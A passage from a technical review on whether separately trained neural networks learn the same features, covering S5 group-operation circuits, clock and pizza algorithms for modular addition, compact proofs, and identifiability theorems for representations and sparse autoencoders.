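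The scores would fit the characters equally well under either explanation, so the 84.8% can't be used to choose between them. For the standard representation, the character is the number of cards that a rearrangement leaves in place, minus one. The score that Chughtai and colleagues predicted for $c$ is therefore the number of cards that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same position, minus one. A network that counts the cosets containing both $ab$ and $c$ would produce the same number apart from the constant.

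### How the two explanations fit together

The coset account was also incomplete, because many choices of values make a neuron silent when $q=r$, but not all of them let the neurons together pick out the right answer. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, worked out how the neurons combine. In the networks they could explain, the 25 kinds of neuron all used the same values $t$. When a neuron fired, it lowered the score of every answer that sent the neuron's card to the neuron's position.

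This provably works. The right answer never loses points, because $q=r$ for each of its cards. A wrong answer gives a difference $t_r-t_q$ for each card and the position it sends that card to. Over the five cards, $q$ and $r$ each take every value from 1 to 5 once, so the five differences add up to zero. They can't all be zero, because the answer is wrong and the five values of $t$ are different. At least one difference is therefore positive, so the answer loses points.

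For example, if neither rearrangement moves any cards, an answer that swaps the cards in positions 1 and 2 is wrong. The differences are −2 for the first card, 2 for the second and 0 for the rest, so this answer loses two points.

The matrices of the standard representation permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and projecting such vectors onto a line gives the values $t$. So each neuron's input weights depend only on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found, and are combinations of matrix entries from one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties has this form.

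Their account also explains some of the variation in features between seeds. $S_5$ has another representation with 4×4 matrices, but networks learn it much less often than the standard one. The smallest set of vectors that it permutes has ten members, so a complete circuit needs 100 kinds of neuron, compared with 25 for the standard representation. Chughtai and colleagues' networks favoured representations in order of the size of this set, smallest first.

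### Testing an interpretation by proof

Wu and colleagues tested all three accounts with compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input. Their program receives the network's weights and an interpretation, and works out a guarantee in four steps:

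1. Build an idealised network that follows the interpretation exactly.
2. Find the smallest margin by which the right answer beats the others in the idealised network.
3. Calculate how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

Suppose the right answer wins by 6 in the idealised network, and the errors can change its lead by at most 4. The real network must then get this input right. If the errors could change the lead by 7, the program can't guarantee the right answer, so it counts the input as wrong. The guarantee therefore holds even if the interpretation is false, though it may then be too weak to be useful.

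Running all 14,400 pairs through the network would give its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of it, so the speed of the proof also matters. In the idealised network that Wu and colleagues describe, the margin is the same for every pair, so checking one pair is enough. The full check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the method measures both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

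The researchers trained 100 networks on $S_5$ from different random starts. All of them had the properties that the two earlier studies described. But a proof based on cosets alone couldn't guarantee more than 0% accuracy for any network. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, because it doesn't specify how the ReLU multiplies the matrices. With the combined account, they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks. The average guarantee across all 100 was 50.4%, because the guarantee for nearly all the others was 0%.

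Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that 45 networks didn't fit their description. In some, the neurons didn't all use the same values $t$, so the differences no longer had to add up to zero. Others lacked some of the necessary neurons. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%, which accounts for all of the overall average of 50.4%. They describe the guarantees as non-vacuous for a majority of networks, but that majority can only be small.

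A tight guarantee is stronger evidence than most interventions on circuits in larger models, because a proof has to account for everything that could change the answer. An intervention tests one prediction, which several explanations may share. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew did not fit the coset explanation, the results still went in the same direction.

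A poor guarantee is much weaker evidence. Researchers have to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a program, and the program may assume larger errors than occur. The 0% for cosets therefore shows only that this program couldn't turn the coset account into a guarantee, and the account could still be correct.

The 45 tight guarantees are good evidence that many separately trained networks use the same algorithm. Another 45 networks don't fit, even though they had the same architecture and task. The networks whose values weren't constant had higher losses and larger weights, so Wu and colleagues suspect that their training got stuck at a worse solution.

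### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition led to a similar dispute. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers to add modulo 59 and reported two different algorithms. Both start by placing the numbers around a circle, so that with frequency $k$ the number $a$ has coordinates $(\cos w_ka,\,\sin w_ka)$, where $w_k=2\pi k/59$.

In the clock algorithm, the network multiplies coordinates of $a$ and $b$ to add their angles, then scores each answer by

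$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which line the average is on. The direction from the centre isn't enough, because the line extends both ways. The network therefore has to double the angle, and it can do so with absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The resulting score is

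$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is small when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the circle, because their average is then close to the centre. In the example modulo 5, the numbers 2 and 4 are 144 degrees apart with frequency 1, so the factor is 0.31. With frequency 2 they are 72 degrees apart and it is 0.81. Using several circles with different frequencies can therefore compensate for a small factor on one of them.

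Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. Their main measure, distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the score of the right answer depends mostly on $a-b$ and near 1 if it barely depends on $a-b$. The measure was 0.17 for a Transformer with constant attention, which gives all tokens equal weight, and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%.

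Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found that they switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention increased. Wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. Many fitted neither description, since only 34% of the one-layer Transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others placed them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

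Results vary less when the architecture stays fixed. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained to add modulo 31 with different seeds and learning rules all had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, well outside the range for networks that use the pizza algorithm.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention all carry out the same abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

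The theorem doesn't help with addition modulo 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that are close together on a circle after relabelling. In the example modulo 5, frequency 1 gives positive scores to the answers 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives them to 1, 3 and 4, so only 1 gets a positive score from both. McCracken and colleagues prove that with randomly chosen frequencies, the number of frequencies needed for one answer to score clearly higher than the rest grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The networks they trained followed this pattern.

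To test the account, they assumed that each neuron in the first layer adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ of the same frequency:

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi fa}{n}+\phi\right)+\cos\left(\frac{2\pi fb}{n}+\phi'\right).$$

They then replaced the real neurons with the best-fitting functions of this kind. Accuracy stayed at 100% for a wide range of training settings in every architecture they tried. After they relabelled the numbers, neurons from a clock network, a pizza network and a network without attention looked much the same. But in deeper Transformers the later layers also needed waves in $a+b$, so the features weren't the same in every layer across architectures.

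The exact shape of the wave may not be universal either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found weights that formed square waves instead of smooth cosines, though the relation between the phases of these waves was the same for different moduli.

The abstract algorithm doesn't specify which frequencies a network will use. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), a wide enough ReLU network can add modulo an odd prime with any set of non-zero frequencies, as long as the phases are suitably arranged. Whether two seeds share their frequencies therefore depends on how many each network learns, and two networks that each learn every frequency necessarily share them all. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the 512 neurons of a network trained modulo 23 covered all 11 possible frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations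 for Group Composition* (2026) similarly found the frequencies spread almost evenly over the neurons.

McCracken and colleagues found that adding another layer, or a trainable encoding of the inputs, reduced the number of frequencies to a handful. If two networks each choose four of the 29 frequencies modulo 59 at random, they will have none in common about 53% of the time. Comparing features could therefore support strong universality in one architecture and reject it in another, even though both use the same abstract algorithm.

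They conjecture that approximate cosets will also explain how networks learn other groups, but they tested only modular addition. For rearrangements, they relied on the work of Stander and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues later found that cosets alone were not enough for a useful guarantee in that case.

### Comparing the shapes

In December 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations* went further and argued that the clock doesn't occur in practice. It compares the shapes that the pre-ReLU activations of first-layer neurons sharing a frequency form over all pairs $(a,b)$. If the phases $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are equal, the activations depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, so the pairs form a disc. If the phases are independent, the network keeps the two points separate, so the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A clock would put all the pairs on a circle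 at this stage.

The study trained 703 networks of each of four kinds, according to its appendix, and recorded which pair of inputs activated each sampled neuron most. In Transformers with constant and with ordinary attention, these pairs were mostly close to $a=b$, as expected if the phases were equal. The distributions for these two kinds were 0.02 apart on a measure of distance, and each was at least 0.097 from the distribution for a network that simply adds the encoded inputs. The study also found a disc in both of the networks it examined from those published by Zhong and colleagues, one clock and one pizza. A network that receives the encoded inputs side by side had a torus.

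This is strong evidence that the two kinds of Transformer begin in nearly the same way, but it's less clear that they use the same algorithm from start to finish. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the three most important circles, the clock network's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the pizza network's fell to 91.4%. When they kept one circle at a time, only the pizza network's errors depended on $a-b$. A shared disc in the first layer doesn't explain these differences, which could arise later.

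The study also treats the disc and the torus as members of one family, because adding the coordinates of the two points turns a torus into a disc. But this addition discards information, since many pairs of nearly opposite numbers end up close to the centre of the disc. On a torus, such pairs are as easy to tell apart as any others.

### The level of description

Much of the disagreement about universality in these networks comes from comparing them at different levels:

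| What two networks would have to share | Result for modular addition |
|---|---|
| Combining several periodic clues about the answer | Shared by all the architectures that McCracken and colleagues tested |
| The shape of the first-layer activations | Nearly the same in both kinds of Transformer, different when the inputs arrive side by side |
| The effect of $a-b$ on the scores | Varies with the amount of attention |
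| The particular frequencies | Can vary with the seed, unless each network learns them all |

The best level depends on the purpose. The most abstract description covers the most networks but makes the fewest predictions about any one of them. To predict which questions a damaged network will get wrong, a researcher needs to know how it handles nearly opposite numbers, so the difference between clocks and pizzas matters. To remove a frequency from a network, they need to know which frequencies it uses, and studying a network trained from another seed may not help.

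Read literally, the *Zoom In* standard requires matching features and weights, so two networks with different frequencies fail it. But if the modulus is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, and the connections between the relabelled features could then match too. It seems reasonable to count such circuits as analogous. Relabelling can't remove all the differences between networks on $S_5$, because it can't turn a representation with 4×4 matrices into one with 5×5 matrices. The variation that Chughtai and colleagues found on $S_5$ is therefore better evidence against strong universality than a change of frequency.

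### What carries over to large models

In these studies, researchers could use group theory to list the possible features before they looked inside a network. Even so, two teams studied the same architecture on the same task and reached different conclusions, and a third had to work out how their observations fitted together. Language and vision models have no equivalent theory, so researchers who study language models have to discover the features first, usually with dictionaries that differ between random seeds.

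Checking every input is also impossible, since a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token inputs. Compact proofs were meant to avoid such checks, but *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tested them only on one-layer Transformers without feed-forward layers, on the task of finding the largest of a few numbers. Even there, small errors with no recognisable structure were a serious obstacle, because the worst-case bounds on them compound. Guarantees about typical inputs might be easier to obtain but would be weaker.

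Modular addition may also make strong universality look less likely than it is in general. With a prime modulus, all the frequencies are equally good for the task, so which ones a network learns depends on chance. Photographs have much less of this symmetry. Swapping fur and wheels throughout a collection of photographs would change the task, so two vision models may be more likely to learn the same features than two networks trained to add modulo 59.

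## Mathematical results on when models must agree

Experiments can only show that the particular networks they compare are similar, but a theorem can cover every network that meets its conditions. The relevant theorems concern identifiability. A network's internal representation is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it up to some stated symmetries.

### What identifiability would add

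In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different probability distributions. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer changes the parameters but not the outputs. Theorists therefore ask whether networks with the same outputs also have the same activations, up to a specified kind of transformation such as a rotation.

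A theorem stating when networks must agree would explain why they do, and would predict agreement between networks that nobody has trained yet. It would also help researchers choose a similarity score. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) argues that a score should ignore exactly those transformations that leave a model's probabilities unchanged. If two networks failed to match, at least one of the theorem's conditions must be false for them, which would narrow down the explanation.

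*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that earlier work often treated as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if training the same kind of model again gives the same representation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden factors that produced the data, such as the position of an object in a scene. Universality requires only statistical identifiability. If every network learned a single feature for a mixture of fur and grass, that feature would still be universal.

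### Equal outputs imply a linear map

The best-known theorem for modern networks is due to Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. It covers models that turn an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, give each possible output $y$ a vector $g(y)$, and compute

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

In a language model, $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is a possible next token, and $f(x)$ is the activations just before the unembedding. Image classifiers have the same form, with classes instead of tokens.

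Suppose that two such models have vectors of the same dimension $M$ and give every output the same probability on every input. Suppose also that they meet a diversity condition, which requires $M$ pairs of outputs for which the differences $g(y)-g(z)$ are linearly independent in both models. Then there is an invertible matrix $A$ such that $f'(x)=Af(x)$ for every input. The diversity condition can hold only if there are at least $M+1$ outputs.

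The proof is short. Dividing $p(y\mid x)$ by $p(z\mid x)$ cancels the denominators, and the logarithm of the ratio is $(g(y)-g(z))\cdot f(x)$. The other model has the same ratio, so

$$(g'(y)-g'(z))\cdot f'(x)=(g(y)-g(z))\cdot f(x).$$

The $M$ pairs give $M$ equations like this. Let $L$ and $L'$ be the matrices whose columns are the differences in the first and second models. The equations then combine into $L'^{\top}f'(x)=L^{\top}f(x)$. The diversity condition makes both matrices invertible, so $f'(x)=(L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}f(x)$. Since $(L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}$ doesn't depend on $x$, it is the required $A$.

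The proof makes no assumption about how a model computes $f$, so the two models can have different depths and architectures.

Roeder and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and compared the last layer and three earlier layers with SVCCA, one of the scores that Lan and colleagues later used to compare dictionaries. The last layers were much more similar than the earlier ones, as the theorem suggests. But the four models have different widths and don't give identical probabilities, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. In smaller image models, similarity rose with the amount of data and the number of hidden neurons.

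### Why individual features stay undetermined

A linear map can mix features. Suppose one network's last layer has a neuron for fur and a neuron for wheels, and its output vectors are $(1,0)$ for "dog", $(0,1)$ for "car" and $(0,0)$ for "other". A picture with a fur activation of 2 and a wheels activation of 1 gets the scores 2, 1 and 0.

In a second network, one neuron computes fur plus wheels and the other computes fur minus wheels, so their activations on this picture are 3 and 1. If the output vectors are $(0.5,\,0.5)$, $(0.5,\,-0.5)$ and $(0,0)$, the scores are again 2, 1 and 0. The two networks give the same scores on every other picture too, although neither neuron in the second network detects fur.

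The second network does have a direction for fur, which is half the sum of its two neurons. The activation along this direction equals that of the first network's fur neuron on every input. But the theorem guarantees a perfectly correlated match for every direction in the first network, including mixtures such as 0.3 of fur plus 0.7 of wheels, and it does not identify which directions are features.

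The theorem also doesn't determine how each network computes these directions. One network might detect fur from fine textures and the other from the outlines of animals. If their outputs were the same on every input the theorem covers, their last layers would match perfectly, but the two fur directions wouldn't be analogues.

### Close outputs are not enough

Two separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of how close they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(p/p')$ under the first model's probabilities $p$, where $p'$ is the second model's probabilities. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even though no linear map makes their representations agree.

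The reason is that very unlikely outputs hardly affect the KL divergence, but the proof of the linear theorem relies on them. Suppose two models see a photograph of a dog:

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Model 2 | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

The KL divergence between the two models is only about 0.0018. But the log of the ratio of cat's probability to car's is 2.2 in the first model and −2.2 in the second, and these log ratios determine the representation. If both small probabilities were 1,000 times smaller, the divergence would also be about 1,000 times smaller, but the log ratios would stay the same.

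Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models that assign the same output vectors to different outputs. Lengthening these vectors makes both models more confident in the same top answer without changing either model's representation $f(x)$. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between their representations never exceeded 0.001. Two classifiers can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have representations that no linear map relates.

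These models were constructed by design, so they show what is possible and not what training tends to produce. Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a last layer of only two dimensions. In one network the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Equally good networks can therefore have different representations. However, the outputs of these two networks weren't close, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, higher than for any of the constructed pairs.

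Some other measures of closeness do give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the average squared difference between two models' scores (logits), after centring the scores for each input. If this is small enough, the last layers must be nearly linearly related. The KL divergence also limits the logit distance if both models give every output at least some probability $\tau$, because then

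$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't be more than 0.00002, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.01 would then give an upper bound of at least 234,000 on the squared logit distance, which is too large to be useful in practice. If only one of the models gives every output a probability of at least $\tau$, a similar but even weaker bound holds.

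This matters because standard training minimises a loss that differs from a KL divergence only by a constant. It also affects distillation. Nielsen and colleagues found that student networks trained to match a teacher's logits preserved the teacher's linearly readable concepts better than students trained with the KL divergence. A student can therefore closely match its teacher's answers without learning the same last-layer representation.

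### Earlier layers

Circuits run through many layers, and the results so far cover only the last. Nelson and colleagues extend them to earlier layers. They assume that repeated training gives the same outputs, and that the layers after the one in question neither stretch nor shrink small distances by more than a factor of $1+L$. The activations in two training runs then agree up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most

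$$\epsilon=c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2},$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ don't depend on the model. The square root is 0.14 for $L=0.01$ and 0.46 for $L=0.1$, so even small distortions weaken the guarantee considerably.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to test, but they point out that several common regularisation methods push networks towards preserving distances. However, an image classifier should give the same answer for very different pictures of dogs, so its later layers have to shrink many of the distances between them. The condition seems more natural for autoencoders, which have to reconstruct their inputs.

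Knowing the activations only up to a rotation doesn't determine the features. Nelson and colleagues propose removing the rotation with independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the activations are as statistically independent as possible. They prove that this determines the axes except for their order and signs, with a small error. This would give a reproducible list of directions, but not necessarily the ones the network uses. For example, fur and legs occur together, so a method that favours independent axes may not separate them properly.

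*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) proves that two language models with similar logits must also be similar in how much each input token influences the output. The proof assumes that this influence varies smoothly and fades with distance, and that the next token depends enough on the one before it. This influence is a property of the function from inputs to outputs, so two models could match on it and still have different circuits.

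### The feature-alignment theorem

A sparse autoencoder is another way to choose directions within a layer. Alongside their experiments on training data, Ghosh and colleagues proved when two SAEs for the same model must agree. One SAE is trained on $N$ activations and the other on a random fraction $q$ of them. Let $D$ and $D'$ hold their decoder directions as columns, each with a length of 1. The distance between the dictionaries is

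$$d(D,D')=\min_P\lVert D-D'P\rVert_F,$$

where $P$ reorders the latents. The theorem states that this distance approaches zero (in probability) as $N$ grows, and so does the same distance for the encoder directions, under four conditions:

1. Both runs have the same objective, including the architecture, preprocessing, sparsity mechanism and loss weights.
2. With enough data, the average loss on each sample approaches the expected loss over all activations, uniformly across parameter settings.
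3. Training gets closer and closer to the lowest possible loss on its sample as the data grow.
4. All SAEs with the lowest expected loss have the same encoder and decoder directions, up to the order of the latents, and are clearly separated from every alternative.

The first two conditions imply that both runs in effect minimise the same function. The third implies that both approach a minimum, and the fourth implies that every minimum has the same features.

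The fourth condition, feature identifiability, assumes much of what a universality claim has to establish. If there is only one best set of features, two successful searches will both find it. The theorem is still useful for diagnosing disagreements. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds meet the first condition, so if they still disagree with plenty of data, the third or fourth condition probably fails. If one SAE has a clearly higher loss on new activations, its training probably stopped at a worse solution. If both losses are equally low, there may be no unique best dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues' stabilised dictionaries suggest that quite different dictionaries can have nearly equal losses.

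The theorem also covers only one model. To apply it to two, we would need their activations to give the SAEs equivalent objectives. They would if the activations differed only by a rotation, because rotating the activations along with the encoder and decoder directions changes neither the latents nor the reconstruction error. But a general linear map could stretch the fur direction and shrink the wheels direction. Errors about fur would then count more in the second SAE's objective, and the best dictionary might use more latents for fur. Equal outputs therefore aren't enough to extend the theorem to two models, even in the last layer.

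### Can anyone verify the fourth condition?

Mathematicians have studied a similar problem in sparse dictionary learning. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2k$, no activation has two different descriptions that each use at most $k$ directions. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have a spark of 3. A description with one direction is therefore unique. With two directions it needn't be, because 2 of the first direction equals −2 of each of the others. (An ordinary SAE would rule out this particular example, since its latents can't be negative.)

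A large spark makes the description unique for a given dictionary, but more than one dictionary may still fit the data. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritise consistent SAE features, explains that a unique dictionary also requires the features to occur in sufficiently varied combinations. If fur and legs always appeared together in the same proportion, no amount of data could separate them.

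Computing the spark is NP-hard, so there is no known fast method for large dictionaries. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that avoids this problem for TopK SAEs, but only if the SAE has exact sparsity and no reconstruction error. Real SAEs don't meet that requirement. For example, the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues tested left 11% of the variance unexplained. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the simple encoders in most SAEs may be unable to find the best sparse description even when the dictionary is known, and that whether SAEs learn identifiable dictionaries at all is poorly understood.

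### Many explanations of one network

The results so far concern whether activations or directions are unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the explanation of a circuit is unique, even within a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could list every possible circuit.

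They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. For each one, they found an average of about 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if intervening on them changed the output exactly as the same intervention on the algorithm would. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

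A single neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible input pairs. It computes OR if "true" means at least 1, and AND if "true" means at least 2. The rest of the network sometimes rules out one interpretation, but often it doesn't.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that richer tasks allow fewer explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

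They acknowledge that toy networks may not be representative. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, so an explanation can fit it unusually easily. But their result still weakens one common argument for universality. Researchers who show that two networks implement the same algorithm should also check whether each network passes the same test for a rival algorithm. Otherwise, the networks may appear to agree only because the test is too permissive.

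Comparing weights avoids part of this problem, because two networks can have the same weights whether we call a neuron OR or AND.

### Symmetries that force particular features

Mathematics can sometimes predict which features a network will learn. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that certain networks must learn Fourier features if their outputs are invariant to a group of transformations, meaning that transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. Fourier features are waves, which networks also learn for modular addition.

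Take a neuron that reads $d$ numbers arranged in a circle. It has complex weights $w_0,\dots,w_{d-1}$ and the output $|\sum_j w_jx_j|^2$. Suppose its output never changes when we move all the numbers one place round the circle. Moving the numbers has the same effect as moving the weights the other way. The moved weights must therefore equal the original ones times a single factor $\lambda$ with an absolute value of 1, since otherwise some input would give a different output. Each weight is then $\lambda$ times the one before it. After $d$ steps we are back at the first weight, so $\lambda^d=1$ (unless all the weights are zero), and

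$$w_j=w_0\,e^{2\pi i kj/d}$$

for some whole number $k$. This is a wave with $k$ cycles around the circle.

For example, the weights $(1,\,i,\,-1,\,-i)$ turn the input $(3,1,0,0)$ into $3+i$, and the output is 10. Moving the input one place gives $(0,3,1,0)$, which the weights turn into $-1+3i$, and the output is again 10. With the weights $(1,0,0,0)$, the same move would change the output from 9 to 0.

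Marchetti and colleagues prove a version of this for every finite group, with irreducible representations in place of waves. Invariance alone doesn't determine which frequency a neuron uses. But if the weights of different neurons are also orthogonal and there are enough neurons to cover the whole input space, every frequency must appear. All such networks then have the same features in this layer, apart from their order and a constant factor for each neuron, which is strong universality for the layer.

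Marchetti and colleagues also trained networks on data with a hidden symmetry group and recovered the group's full multiplication table from the weights. But the training loss directly rewarded both invariance and orthogonal weights, so this doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them.

The theorem's assumption of complex weights is important. With real weights, $\lambda$ could only be 1 or −1, so an invariant neuron's weights would have to be constant or alternate in sign. A network with real weights would need pairs of neurons to represent other waves, one for the cosine and one for the sine, and the theorem doesn't cover this case. In deep networks, the theorem applies only to the first layer, and it is unclear whether it extends to attention. It also doesn't explain Gabor filters, the best-known universal feature in vision, because each filter covers only a small patch of the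 image and the theorem's waves cover all of it.

### Which conditions real models meet

Only a few of these conditions are known to hold for the models that interpretability researchers study:

| Condition | Language models | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are inner products of two vectors | Holds for the GPT models | Holds for standard classifiers |
| Output vectors span the whole last layer | Easily met by GPT-2 | Fails for many ImageNet models |
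| Separately trained models have equal outputs | False in practice | False in practice |
| Their logits are close enough for a useful guarantee | Unverified | Unverified |
| Later layers nearly preserve distances | Unverified | Unverified, and doubtful |
| There is one best sparse dictionary | Unverified, and doubtful for some latents | Unverified |
| Outputs are exactly invariant to a finite group | No obvious group | Approximate at best |

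GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions in its last layer, so it has far more output vectors than it needs to span that layer. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 1,000 output vectors, one per class, but 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer. The differences between those vectors span at most 999 dimensions, so two ResNets with identical outputs could still differ freely in the other 1,049. An extension that Nelson and colleagues cite covers such cases, but it identifies only the part of the representation that the outputs depend on.

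Logit closeness is the easiest of the unverified conditions to check, because researchers can compute the logits of any two open models with the same tokenizer. Nielsen and colleagues' earlier guarantee uses a different distance between outputs, which would have to be below about 0.00065 for models with 768 dimensions, such as GPT-2 small. Even their two-dimensional CIFAR-10 classifiers weren't close enough for the guarantee to be informative.
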